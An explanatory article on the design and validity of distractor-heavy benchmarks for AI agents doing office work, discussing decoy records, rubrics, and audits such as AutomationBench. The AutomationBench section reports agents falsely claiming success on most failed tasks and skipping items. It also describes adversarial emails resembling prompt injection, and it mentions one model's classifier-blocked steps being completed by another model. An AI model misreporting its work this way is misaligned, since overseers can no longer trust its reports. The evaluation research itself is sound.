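# Distractor-heavy knowledge-work benchmarks: design, validity and use in AI system cards

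## What distractor-heavy benchmarks are and what makes a test valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, graded in a fixed way, that researchers and developers use to compare AI models. Distractor-heavy knowledge-work benchmarks, a recent kind, give an AI agent (a model that can search files, operate software and send messages on its own) an office task surrounded by material it has to set aside, such as duplicate customer records, superseded policies, or requests from people with no authority to make them. Knowledge work here means work that produces a document, a decision or a correct change to records, as in tax, legal, sales or finance jobs. Scores on these benchmarks are often low, and a low score is hard to interpret. The agent may lack an ability that the job requires, or it may have failed because of a distractor that has little to do with the job.

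### A renewal task with three traps

In an invented task, an agent in a software company's sales department is told to send renewal quotes to the three customers whose contracts end this month, at the discount company policy allows. It has a customer database, a folder of policy documents and a mailbox.

One of the customers, Northgate Dental, has two records in the database. One is current, and the other dates from before Northgate moved offices and lists an old price and a contact who has left. The policy folder contains a discount policy that allows 15% off a renewal and a memo from four months later that cuts the discount to 10%. An unverified sender has also emailed to ask for 40% off Northgate's renewal, writing as if someone had already agreed to it. A correct solution has three quotes with 10% off, and Northgate's uses the current price and goes to the current contact.

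A distractor is irrelevant, outdated or misleading task material that a correct solution must set aside. The old policy, the 40% email and the stale Northgate entry are all distractors. The Northgate entry is also a decoy record, which is a distractor in the form of a database entry, contact or file that resembles the right one. Together the three are stacked distractors, because the agent must handle all of them correctly to pass. An agent that finds the right record and applies the memo but then grants the 40% fails, and a table of passes and failures shows the same result for it as for an agent that never sent anything.

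### From exam options to cluttered offices

The term "distractor" comes from multiple-choice exams. Shin, Guo and Gierl (2019) explain in *Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches* that test writers call the wrong options distractors because they are plausible enough to draw in students with only partial knowledge. Good distractors come from mistakes that students really make. A subject specialist can guess at those mistakes, but the guesses may not match what students believe, so Shin and colleagues prefer to collect errors from written answers. They extracted 22 misconceptions from 1,515 answers by tenth-grade biology students to use as wrong options.

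Exam writers also check their distractors after the exam. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, reviewed 514 questions from a nursing programme in Hong Kong. They counted a distractor as non-functioning if fewer than 5% of examinees chose it, or if it had positive discrimination, meaning roughly that stronger students chose it more often than weaker ones. They found that 12.3% of the questions had no functioning distractors. The discrimination check also works well for tests of AI agents, because a wrong option that attracts the best candidates is often a sign of an ambiguous question or a mistaken answer key. If the more capable models kept choosing the "wrong" Northgate record, evaluators should check the task for errors before blaming the models.

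Tests of office work developed separately. In the 1950s, Frederiksen, Saunders and Wand built the In-Basket Test for a US Air Force staff school (*Research in Support of Curriculum Development in a Selected Service School*, 1955). The examinee played four roles in a fictitious air wing, including commanding officer, and received background information, papers from the files and an in-basket of letters and memoranda. The examinee then wrote replies as they would on the job, with no options to pick from. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines a "job sample test" as a test of someone's ability to perform the tasks that make up a job. A benchmark of office tasks is much the same thing for software.

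Researchers have also studied how children handle irrelevant information in maths problems. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, a study of third to sixth graders, tested whether experienced pupils solve word problems superficially, by recognising the type of problem. Among other methods, it compared problems with and without numbers that play no part in the solution. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a similar method on language models in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, and accuracy fell sharply. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems in which they could control the distracting content precisely.

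By 2026, benchmarks were placing distractors in the agent's environment rather than in the question. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) puts decoy records and misleading inputs in simulated business applications. Shepard and Salimans both work at Zapier, which sells workflow automation. *DuMateBench* (2026) uses workspace files as distractors, including backups, old versions and documents with conflicting values.

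This move added a new way to fail, which is not finding the right document. An exam candidate sees every option on the page and knows that one of them is right, but an agent with a folder and a search tool may never open the memo. If it quotes 15%, it may have read both documents and trusted the wrong one, or it may have stopped searching after the first hit and never compared them. The customer receives the same quote in both cases.

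### The parts of a test

A harness is the software that gives a model its task, files and tools and collects its output for grading. For the renewal task, it would load the database, give the model search and email functions, show it the result of each action, and save whatever it sent. Harnesses differ between benchmarks. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) describes one benchmark in which the agent uses search and request tools to reach simulated applications, and another that gives the agent a command line and a file system.

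The harness, meaning the software around the model, can matter as much as the model itself. *DuMateBench* compared five agent systems running on the same model, Opus 4.8, while adding distractors to the workspace. Between the normal and the noisiest condition, four systems lost between 9.49 and 20.08 percentage points, while the fifth, DuMate, lost 1.67. The harness probably accounts for much of this difference. DuMate shares its name with the benchmark, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the spread among the other four systems shows that a model has no single level of distractibility.

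A rubric is a list of separately graded requirements for an answer or work product. A rubric for the renewal task might have five: all three customers receive a quote, Northgate's quote goes to the current contact, the base prices are current, the policy discount is 10%, and nobody receives an offer of 40%. An agent whose only mistake is to overlook the memo meets four of the five. Its mean criterion-pass rate, the average share of requirements met, is 80% on this task. The task adds nothing to its all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which every requirement is met. *Object-Oriented Harness* reports both kinds of figure for the same set of workspace tasks, and readers need both to interpret the results.

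A held-out set is a set of test tasks that the benchmark's owner keeps private so that nobody can train a model on them. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) described the older custom of dividing a benchmark's questions into portions for training, tuning and the final test. That works only if the final portion stays out of the training data, and The Markup noted that the older a public test is, the more likely it is that models have already been trained on it. A model trained on the renewal task could learn that the later memo takes precedence and that the 40% email is bogus, without getting better at other renewals.

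The score may end up in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests. There, or in the table that accompanies a launch, it is usually a single number beside those of competing models. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel, who has worked on standards for benchmark quality, examined one such table from the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table gave a score of 87% on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. One reader might infer that the model can write a research paper, another that it can help with school homework. The score does not establish either of these very different claims.

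### What makes a reading of a score valid

Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades and has terms for it. A construct is the ability or quality that a test's author wants to measure. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, nobody can measure a model's capability directly, as they could a person's height, so evaluators must infer it from scores. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct.

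The standard account of validity is by Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service. He argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of a test's scores, not to the test itself. So asking whether the renewal task is valid is pointless until someone has stated what passing it should show.

Messick named two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of the construct. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something outside the construct. If that outside factor lowers scores, the result is construct-irrelevant difficulty. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge written in needlessly demanding prose, which gives poor readers a lower score than their knowledge deserves. Stray clues can also raise scores, which he called construct-irrelevant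 easiness.

Both threats are easy to produce with the renewal task. The construct might be the ability to handle renewals correctly and unsupervised in an ordinary sales office. Without the stale record, the old policy and the email, the agent has three addresses and one discount, and does little more than fill in a template. A high score on this version would not show whether the agent can decide which record and which rule to trust, which is much of what makes the work error-prone.

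Putting the traps back fixes only part of the problem. In the full task, the only request for a special discount is illegitimate, but real sales offices also grant exceptions, such as a 40% reduction that the sales director approved in writing. An agent that ignores every email about a special discount passes the test, but in a real office it would break the director's promise to a customer. The task therefore still underrepresents the construct, and it rewards an agent for ignoring all such requests as if it had judged which were legitimate.

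The memo would add irrelevant difficulty if it had no date and nothing in the files showed whether it came before or after the policy. So would two Northgate records that both looked current if only the task's author knew which was right. A careful employee would ask a colleague. If the harness provides nobody to ask, the agent has to guess, and a wrong guess isn't evidence of how well it can handle renewals. A grader that requires a subject line the instruction never mentioned also adds irrelevant difficulty.

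Most disputes concern less obvious cases. Messick conceded that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue", especially in realistic simulations of complex work. He pointed out that skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but still be part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers called mathematical power. Similarly, the Northgate duplicate adds irrelevant difficulty to a test of whether a model can apply a discount rule, but choosing the right record is part of the job if the test is whether a model can run renewals alone.

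AI benchmarks often lack the evidence to settle such questions. In 2024 the linguist Emily Bender told The Markup that the creators of the benchmarks she knew had not established that their tests measured understanding. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey that cites the review. Omitting these statistics is a less serious fault than being unclear about what a test measures, but it suggests that little checking is customary.

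### The dispute over clutter

Benchmarks include distractors to make tests more like real work. Shi and colleagues observed that most benchmark problems resemble exam problems, in which all the information is relevant, whereas people in real situations must first work out what they need. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) makes the same point about office work, where a single task often means navigating dozens of files with related content. If models cope badly with irrelevant material, a test without it overstates their ability, and a company that buys an agent based on that test will be disappointed. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11 datasets after adding random documents, irrelevant chat histories and passages that closely resemble the useful ones, and reports performance drops of up to 80%. Although this is the largest drop rather than the typical one, it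 is strong evidence that distractors matter.

One objection to distractor-heavy benchmarks is that an author can lower any score by adding traps. If an agent handles each trap correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass about 73% of tasks with three traps and about 35% of tasks with ten. Authors also have a motive to keep adding traps, because popular benchmarks soon reach saturation, meaning that leading models score too high for the test to separate them. Authors can also pick the traps that work. Shepard and Salimans write that they hardened tasks that were too easy, using techniques they had developed by finding out what current models struggle with. A low score on a test built this way is partly a result of how the traps were chosen.

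Both sides can be right that offices are cluttered and that benchmark authors can overdo the clutter. Their disagreement is about particular tasks, and it depends on whether a competent employee with the same files and tools could get the renewal quotes right, and on how often a duplicate record, a superseded policy and a fraudulent request turn up in the same piece of work. Both questions can be answered, and a benchmark whose authors have looked into them is much easier to defend than one whose authors simply call it realistic.

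The distractors must also cause the failures, which an experiment can test. An ablation removes or changes one ingredient of a task and leaves the rest fixed. Here, that would mean deleting the stale Northgate record and running the agent again, enough times to rule out luck. If the agent still sends the quote to the wrong place, the decoy was not the problem. If it now succeeds, the decoy was at least part of the cause, and one would still need to check whether real customer databases contain duplicates like that one.

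## Stating what the score should show

Before creating any decoy records, a benchmark's author should write down the claim that the score has to support, because that claim determines whether a decoy such as the duplicate Northgate record belongs in the test. The author should also write down what a high score would not show. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks of paid digital work for the research group Epoch AI. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with practical usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that AI can automate a whole profession. Similarly, the renewal task ends when the quotes go out, so passing it would not show that an agent can negotiate with a customer who writes back.

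### Three constructs in one task

A task with distractors can mix three constructs. Execution is doing the work from clean inputs, in this case producing three correct quotes from one record per customer and a single policy. Selection is finding the relevant material and discarding the rest, such as the stale Northgate record and the superseded policy. Refusal is declining misleading or unauthorised requests, such as the email asking for a 40% discount.

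Selection and refusal are easy to confuse because both involve setting something aside. An agent can choose between the policy and the memo by comparing their dates, but this doesn't work for the email. The email may well be the newest document in the mailbox, but the agent still has to work out whether its sender can authorise a discount.

Suppose Northgate has 30 licences at $300 each. The full price is $9,000, and the correct quote with 10% off is $8,100, but the agent quotes $5,400. It may have read the memo and granted the 40% anyway, which is a failure of refusal. It may have taken an old price of $200 from the stale record and correctly deducted 10%, which is a failure of selection. Or it may have found the right record and the right discount but billed 20 licences instead of 30, which is a failure of execution that could happen even if the files contained no distractors.

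The three totals match only because the figures are invented, and the errors have different remedies. The company could fix the stale price by cleaning up its database, and could catch the 40% discount by requiring a manager's approval for large discounts. Neither measure would help with the miscounted licences.

*Agentic Full-Stack Benchmarking for Knowledge Work*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk reviewing work from ServiceNow and elsewhere, argues that an agent's safety and security cannot be meaningfully separated from its performance on the main task. This is right for a company deciding whether to let an agent send quotes unsupervised, since a quote with an unauthorised discount is not a completed renewal. But developers need separate results to know what to fix, and anyone citing a low score as evidence of distractibility needs them too.

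### How often authors define what they measure

*Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmark articles, recommends measuring the parts of a construct separately when it has several. Its 29 expert reviewers found that 61.2% of the benchmarks targeted a composite of several abilities, as the renewal task does. They also found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one.

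Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers were lenient and accepted evidence such as authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users intend. The review covers papers from leading conferences up to 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so its percentages may not hold for commercial benchmarks of office work.

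The review recommends measuring only the intended phenomenon. If a benchmark requires a strict output format, for instance, its developers should test formatting separately and allow retries. If it relies on background knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, they should test that knowledge first and adjust the scores. For a renewal task meant to measure selection, they would first give the agent the correct record and the memo and check that it can write the quote. If it can't, its failure on the full task is poor evidence about selection. If the task is instead meant to measure unsupervised renewals, writing the quote is part of the construct and needs no such correction.

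Even a clear definition doesn't guarantee that the tasks match it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. If these concept labels were informative, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. This often didn't hold among the capability benchmarks. Sometimes benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, ranked models more similarly than benchmarks that shared a concept. One social-bias benchmark, when scored for accuracy, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

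Desai and colleagues excluded tasks with more than one turn, so their results do not cover agents working in simulated offices, but their method would still be useful there. An evaluator could rank several agents on a clean version of the renewal task, a version with only the stale documents and a version with only the fraudulent email. If the rankings differed clearly, a single score would not show how the agents' relative performance depends on the distractor. Similar rankings would be harder to interpret, because a generally stronger model may do better on all three versions even if they test different abilities.

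### Four fields for describing a task

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose a one-page record that makes the link between a task and a claim easier to check. It has four fields:

- **Represented activity:** the kind of work that the task stands for.
- **Tested setting:** the role, source materials, tools and other conditions under which the agent works.
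- **Required work product:** what the agent must deliver, including the properties that the next person to use it depends on.
- **Evaluated result:** the parts of that product that the grading actually covers.

Hua and colleagues derived a vocabulary for the activity field from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They started with 18,796 descriptions of job tasks and kept 12,464, mostly by limiting the list to occupations needing at least medium preparation. They then clustered a narrower set of 8,372 by similarity and merged the 108 clusters by hand into 18 activities: analysis, administration, design, inspection, troubleshooting, record-keeping, teaching, procedure execution, representation, coordination, creative production, fabrication, appraisal, advising, investigation, emergency response, self-study and rule enforcement.

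Analysis is the largest category, with 1,732 descriptions, and rule enforcement is the smallest, with 30. These counts do not measure how much time workers spend on each activity. Two independent reviewers matched all 18 labels to their definitions, although the distinction between procedure execution and record-keeping was weak.

The record is most useful for comparing the product a task requires with the result that was evaluated. Hua and colleagues call it an evaluation gap when the grading ignores a property that the instructions or the benchmark's own claims call for, and a scope boundary when only an analyst's knowledge of the wider job suggests the property. One task in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional deliverables, is to build a risk assessment tool for grant reviews. A real grants office would need a log of who signed off each assessment, but neither the task nor the benchmark's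 claims mention one, so its absence is a scope boundary, which limits what a score can show but doesn't make the score wrong.

The third version of their paper, from November 2026, includes an audit of APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark from Mercor, which sells expert-made training data. The audit covers all 25 public Integration tasks, in which an agent must connect cloud and business services. Two authors independently compared each task's tests with the source data that should determine the output. The tests covered all of the source-determined content in 12 tasks, some of it in 10 and none of it in 3, so in 13 tasks an agent could alter some of that content and still pass. Eleven of those 13 involve collections of records, whereas 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value.

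Hua and colleagues confirmed the problem by running two of the tasks. One requires a script that uploads a file of users. They wrote a script that uploaded only the first row, another that scrambled every email address, and a third that uploaded five dummy users from an internal specification instead of the file named in the instructions. All three scripts passed all six tests, and adding one comparison with the source file was enough to catch them. The other task is to archive support tickets, and a script that uploaded an empty table without querying the ticketing system passed all 14 tests.

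The dummy-user script is the most relevant to distractors, because it follows the wrong document and still passes. A benchmark with gaps like this could overstate an agent's ability to select the right material, however many decoys it contained. The audit does not show how often models benefited from the gaps, so it gives no estimate of how inflated APEX-SWE scores are. The coding looks fairly reliable. The two coders agreed on 21 of the 25 tasks, and a third author later agreed with the settled codes on all 25, but the team had by then used those same tasks to clarify its definitions.

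For the renewal task, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Represented activity | Procedure execution (applying the discount policy), record-keeping (retrieving the current customer record) and representation (making an offer on the company's behalf) |
| Tested setting | A sales role; a customer database with one duplicate; a policy folder with one superseded policy; a mailbox with one unauthorised request and no legitimate exceptions |
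| Required work product | A quote to each of the three customers whose contracts end this month, at current prices with 10% off, and no quotes to anyone else |
| Evaluated result | Whether all three quotes went out, Northgate's contact, the base prices, the 10% discount, and the absence of any 40% offer |

Comparing the last two rows shows an evaluation gap in the rubric. The instruction covered only customers whose contracts end this month, but an agent could also send a 10% renewal offer to a customer whose contract runs for another year and still meet all five requirements. A sixth requirement would close the gap.

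A sales manager might like a note explaining why the memo overrides the policy, but the instruction doesn't ask for one, so leaving it out of the rubric ordinarily just limits the benchmark's scope. The omission becomes a problem if the benchmark's author claims to test whether agents can work out which policy is in force. An agent that happened to open only the memo would quote the right discount without comparing it with the policy, and would still get credit for working out which one applied.

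### Traps in the framing of the problem

Some benchmarks put the trap in how the task presents the problem, so a model can use every document correctly and still do the wrong job. KWBench, for example, has 223 tasks from practitioners in fields such as acquisitions, contract negotiation and clinical pharmacy. Its stated construct is unprompted problem recognition, meaning whether a model identifies the kind of situation it faces before it starts work.

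One KWBench task is to write a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has driven colleagues away. He once sued a former employer for wrongful termination, and he alone runs three critical systems, but both facts appear in the files without emphasis. The plan could therefore become evidence in court. Goals such as "demonstrate professionalism", which are normal in a coaching document, would make it easy for his lawyer to argue that the standard was biased.

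Each task has five mandatory requirements, and a model that misses any of them scores zero. The best of the 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6 (since superseded), met all five on 61 of 219 tasks, or 27.9%. On the tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60% of the secondary requirements, which reward depth and thoroughness. One would expect this pattern from a model that writes competent answers to the wrong problem.

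The trap is appropriate here because KWBench is meant to measure whether a model notices the hidden problem. Telling the model that the engineer is likely to sue would remove the test. The scores are harder to defend as a measure of recognition alone. One mandatory requirement in each task covers basic facts from the files, so a model that reads them carelessly can score zero even if it recognizes the hidden problem. Other requirements prescribe a particular solution, so a model that saw the legal risk but included feedback from colleagues in the plan would also score zero.

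KWBench's developers acknowledge that they have no human baseline and did not rerun the tasks with the underlying problem spelled out. That rerun would help separate models that miss the problem from models that recognize it but can't solve it. Until someone does it, the 27.9% score is better read as the rate at which the model both recognized the problem and handled it as the rubric required.

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) aim to measure a much broader construct, namely whether an agent can do the multi-document research that clients pay management consultants for. All three work at Deccan AI, which sells training data and model evaluations. Their 70 prompts come with two to four files each and contain what they call cognitive traps. Some traps imitate human error, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. Others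 are calculations in which using the first plausible number leads to a confident wrong answer.

A freight task shows how such a trap works. The agent has to choose between a fixed shipping contract at $9.9 million and the spot market, which costs $4.95 million plus the price of 8,100 tons of fuel. A policy file contains a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton, but the policy requires the current market price. At $400, the spot market costs $8.19 million and looks cheaper. At $620, it costs about $9.97 million, and the fixed contract is cheaper.

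Checking whether a figure is still valid is part of a consultant's job, so this trap suits the construct. The answer key is less sound because the two options cost the same at a market price of about $611 a ton, which is within the range of around $600 to $650 that Asthana and colleagues give for mid-2026. An agent that avoided the trap and found a price of $605 would correctly recommend the spot market, but its recommendation would not match the expected answer.

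Another of their worked examples has the opposite problem. The task is to identify the main performance gaps at a call centre and the best remedies, but the prompt also specifies the report's last line, which names two of the gaps and the recommended remedy. Messick would have called this construct-irrelevant easiness.

Former consultants graded three research agents' responses on a five-part quality scale and a checklist averaging 14.9 items per task. To count as acceptable, a response had to pass at least 80% of the checklist and average at least 2.5 out of 3 for quality, with no zeros. OpenAI's o3-deep-research met this standard on 15.7% of prompts, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each met it on 12.9%. On 45 of the 70 prompts, no agent produced an acceptable response.

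There is little evidence that the traps caused these low scores. Asthana and colleagues used a language model to tag the graders' comments by type of failure. It tagged 47 of the 210 responses for missing a trap, 96 for arithmetic errors that carried through the work, and 81 for fabricated data. A response could have several tags. Of the 181 responses that fell short of the standard, at least 134 had no trap tag. The true share of failures involving traps may be higher, because a wrong number taken from a trap can later look like an arithmetic error. The tags also agreed poorly with those from a simpler keyword-based classifier. Asthana and colleagues report no runs with the traps removed, so their results cannot show how much the traps lowered the scores.

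## Placing distractors in a simulated workplace

Asthana and colleagues put traps in two to four files per prompt. AutomationBench, which Shepard and Salimans released in April 2026, gives the agent a small simulated company with customer records, inboxes, calendars, spreadsheets and chat channels, any of which can contain distractors. Its developers published example tasks that list the planted records, so readers can judge individual distractors.

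### From customer workflows to tasks

Zapier first built the benchmark to choose models for its own use, according to its launch post, *Introducing AutomationBench* (Clifton, 2026). That is somewhat reassuring, because a misleading test would have cost Zapier money.

Shepard and Salimans wanted workflows that were difficult to set up, so they started with ones that customers had submitted with negative feedback on Zapier's Agents service. They discarded all customer data, keeping only the outlines of the workflows. They then grouped the outlines into clusters and kept those relevant to six domains: sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Three language models helped generate tasks from these, in many passes aimed at realism, difficulty and a variety of applications.

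The workflows in AutomationBench come from real customers, but the records, policies and distractors are synthetic. The sample also leans towards work that an AI agent had already done badly. An agent that scores 50% on the benchmark would therefore not necessarily fail half of the automations that Zapier's customers run.

In every task, the agent receives one instruction and has nobody to ask for clarification. It must change at least one record, and a program must be able to check the result without interpreting prose. If the work calls for judgement, such as rating a sales lead, the agent must record its verdict in a field. These rules make the grading reproducible, but they also mean that every distractor needs a definite right answer, even in situations where an employee would ask someone.

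### Finding the right interface

The benchmark simulates 47 applications, including Gmail, Zoom, Slack and Google Sheets, with about 500 API endpoints in total. An endpoint is an address where a program can read or change an application's data. The agent has two tools for using these endpoints. Search takes keywords and returns the five best-matching endpoint descriptions, ranked by BM25, a standard word-matching formula. Execute sends a request to an endpoint and returns the response.

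In the renewal task, an agent might search for "list contacts", choose one of the five results, request the contacts, and then search again for an endpoint that sends email. The simulated applications keep the required fields, multi-page results and common error codes of the real ones. The agent can make several calls per step and rarely reaches the 50-step limit.

Finding endpoints is a difficulty unrelated to distractors. Shepard and Salimans measured its effect by changing the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9.6% of tasks with the standard tools, 12.8% with simplified tools based on Zapier's internal actions, and 14.3% when given only the simplified tools that each task needed. Zapier has a commercial interest in showing that its own tools help, but the gain was small. Gemini still failed about 86% of tasks when given only the tools it needed, so the search for endpoints explains little of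 its low score.

### What the developers planted

Some of the clutter in AutomationBench only makes relevant information harder to find. Shepard and Salimans added irrelevant data, made key facts visible only in the response to a tool call, and left it unclear which application holds a fact. For example, an agent may expect a customer's details to be in the customer database when they are in a spreadsheet.

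Other clutter is made up of decoy records. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes a worked example with three customers named Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation, each with a "Platform Deal". The task's spreadsheets contain outdated exchange rates and customer tiers alongside the current ones.

Policies make tasks more complex because some rules take priority over others. In one published task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event, and the agent must mark the less important one as rescheduled. A spreadsheet ranks the reasons for keeping a meeting, with a top executive's attendance first, the word "PRIORITY" in the agenda second and external guests third. The calendar event includes the chief technology officer, so the agent should mark the Zoom meeting with outside partners as rescheduled.

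This task also has an adversarial input, meaning material meant to persuade the agent to take a wrong action. One of the partners has emailed to say that the Zoom meeting is critical and the other meeting should move. Under the policy, only internal leadership can change the rules, and the agent must ignore requests from external partners.

A document that overrides what a user seems to want can look like a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads. A model trained to resist such attacks might distrust a genuine policy. Shepard and Salimans therefore mention the policy documents in the task prompts, so that the agent knows to consult them. Otherwise, an agent could fail to apply a policy because it suspected an attack, and the benchmark would not distinguish that refusal from a failure to select the relevant information.

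### A fire drill and five wrong emails

Another published task asks the agent to add a fire drill to the Facilities project in Asana, a project management application, under the February section. The details are in the latest unread email from the facilities team about a fire drill. Before creating the entry, the agent must check a spreadsheet of rules on which emails it may act on. Afterwards it must notify a Slack channel called #ops-updates. The inbox contains 30 unrelated emails and these six candidates:

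| Sender | Sent | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 26 January, 10:00 | Read | An earlier message |
| Facilities | 28 January, 09:15 | Unread | The fire drill, due 18 February, with the tag "Compliance" |
| Facilities | 28 January, 10:00 | Unread | An annual safety audit |
| Maintenance | 28 January, 11:00 | Unread | A fire drill annex from the wrong team |
| Facilities | 29 January, 08:00 | Unread | A draft marked as not for action |
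| Facilities | 29 January, 09:00 | Unread | A notice marked "SUPERSEDED" |

An agent that takes the newest unread message gets the wrong one. The spreadsheet has two relevant rules among 15 irrelevant ones. Under these two rules, the agent must not act on drafts or superseded emails, and must use the most recent valid email in place of a superseded one. Working backwards from the newest message, the agent should discard the superseded notice, the draft, the maintenance email and the audit, which leaves the message from 09:15 on 28 January. It then has to create the entry with the right name and date, put it in the right section, tag it and post the notification.

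The grading program inspects only the final state of the applications, and the agent passes only if all 11 checks succeed. Five checks are for things that should be true, such as the entry being in the February section with its tag. Of the other six, four check that there is no entry based on the audit, the annex, the draft or the superseded notice, and two check that there are no messages in the wrong Slack channels. Without such negative checks, an agent could pass by creating an entry for every email, since the right one would be among them.

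The negative checks could also help diagnose failures, because most of them correspond to a particular decoy. An agent that created an entry from the draft was fooled by the draft, while one that created no entry at all probably failed for another reason. Shepard and Salimans do not report how often each kind of check failed, although this would be some of the most useful evidence on whether the decoys work. Researchers could count these failures themselves on the 600 public tasks.

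One of the positive checks is questionable because it requires the Slack message to contain the exact text "Due: 2026-02-18", while the published request is only to let the channel know that the entry exists. A message with "due 18 February" would fail. Shepard and Salimans note that they simplified their examples, so the full task may specify the wording. If it doesn't, the check adds difficulty unrelated to what the benchmark is meant to measure.

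### Scores and errors since launch

At launch, Opus 4.7 had the best score, 9.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.6% and GPT-5.4 at 7.6%. The small model Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5%. By early December 2026, the best results in each domain on Zapier's leaderboard were much higher:

| Domain | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.0% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.0% |
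| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65.0% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59.0% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46.0% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.3% |

These six figures average about 58%, so no single model in the domain rankings can have an overall score above that. Zapier excludes Claude Fable 5.1 from these rankings because another model had to complete the steps that its safety classifier blocked. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than four times the best overall score at launch. Some of the rise may come from corrections to the benchmark, since the leaderboard is now at version 1.0.6 and the developers had planned to keep fixing bugs. Corrections are unlikely to account for most of it.

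*Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a version of AutomationBench with 657 private tasks and partial credit. An agent earns credit for the share of objectives it completes, but gets none for a task in which it does something forbidden. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 42.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on this version, which isn't comparable with Zapier's pass rates. Finance was the hardest domain at the time, and agents completed about half as large a share of objectives there as in support and operations. In Zapier's December results, however, the best finance score is well above the best support score. The scoring methods and models differ, but the contrast is a reason not to treat any domain as inherently hard for AI.

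Shepard and Salimans also found that when the launch models failed, they usually claimed to have succeeded. They did so in 72% of Opus 4.7's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's. Agents gave up when a generic search found nothing, or assumed that data would be in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. Given a list of 12 emails or eight sales leads, they often processed only some and then reported that the job was done. They also paraphrased text they had been told to include exactly.

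None of these common failures consists of choosing a decoy. Announcing success after a failed attempt can follow any mistake, including using the wrong record. Giving up on a search, skipping items and rewording required text are mostly failures of persistence and care, though clutter probably makes the search failures worse by burying the right material.

Further evidence comes from a check that the developers ran to confirm that the tasks were solvable. They wrote a hint sheet for each task that listed the endpoints to call and gave clues about the parameters, but not their values. With these hints, even small models such as Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. Apparently a weak model can often get past the decoys once it knows which endpoints to call, but this evidence is only suggestive, since a clue about a parameter might also help the model pick the right record.

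Opus 4.7 and Gemini scored nearly the same at launch but passed largely different tasks. Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved, and Opus failed 70% of those Gemini solved. Different models may have trouble with different layers of a task. Luck could also explain much of the difference, because each score comes from a single run. The overall score typically varies by no more than 1% between runs, but the set of tasks a model passes could vary far more.

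### Volume and contradiction in AA-Briefcase

Most of the difficulty in AA-Briefcase comes from the amount of material and the contradictions in it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the benchmark has 91 tasks in four private projects, each simulating several weeks of work in a field such as data science or corporate strategy. The projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. The agent must produce deliverables such as financial models and board presentations, often from hundreds of input files.

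Experts who had worked at companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months developing the tasks and presumably wrote many of the contradictions on purpose, so the difference from AutomationBench is one of degree. Still, a contradiction spread over a long Slack history is harder to label than an email marked "SUPERSEDED", and a wrong number in a presentation is harder to trace back to the message that caused it.

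Graders check each deliverable against a rubric and compare its analysis and presentation with those of another model's work. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo rating, a score used in chess that depends on a player's results against others. At launch in June 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements.

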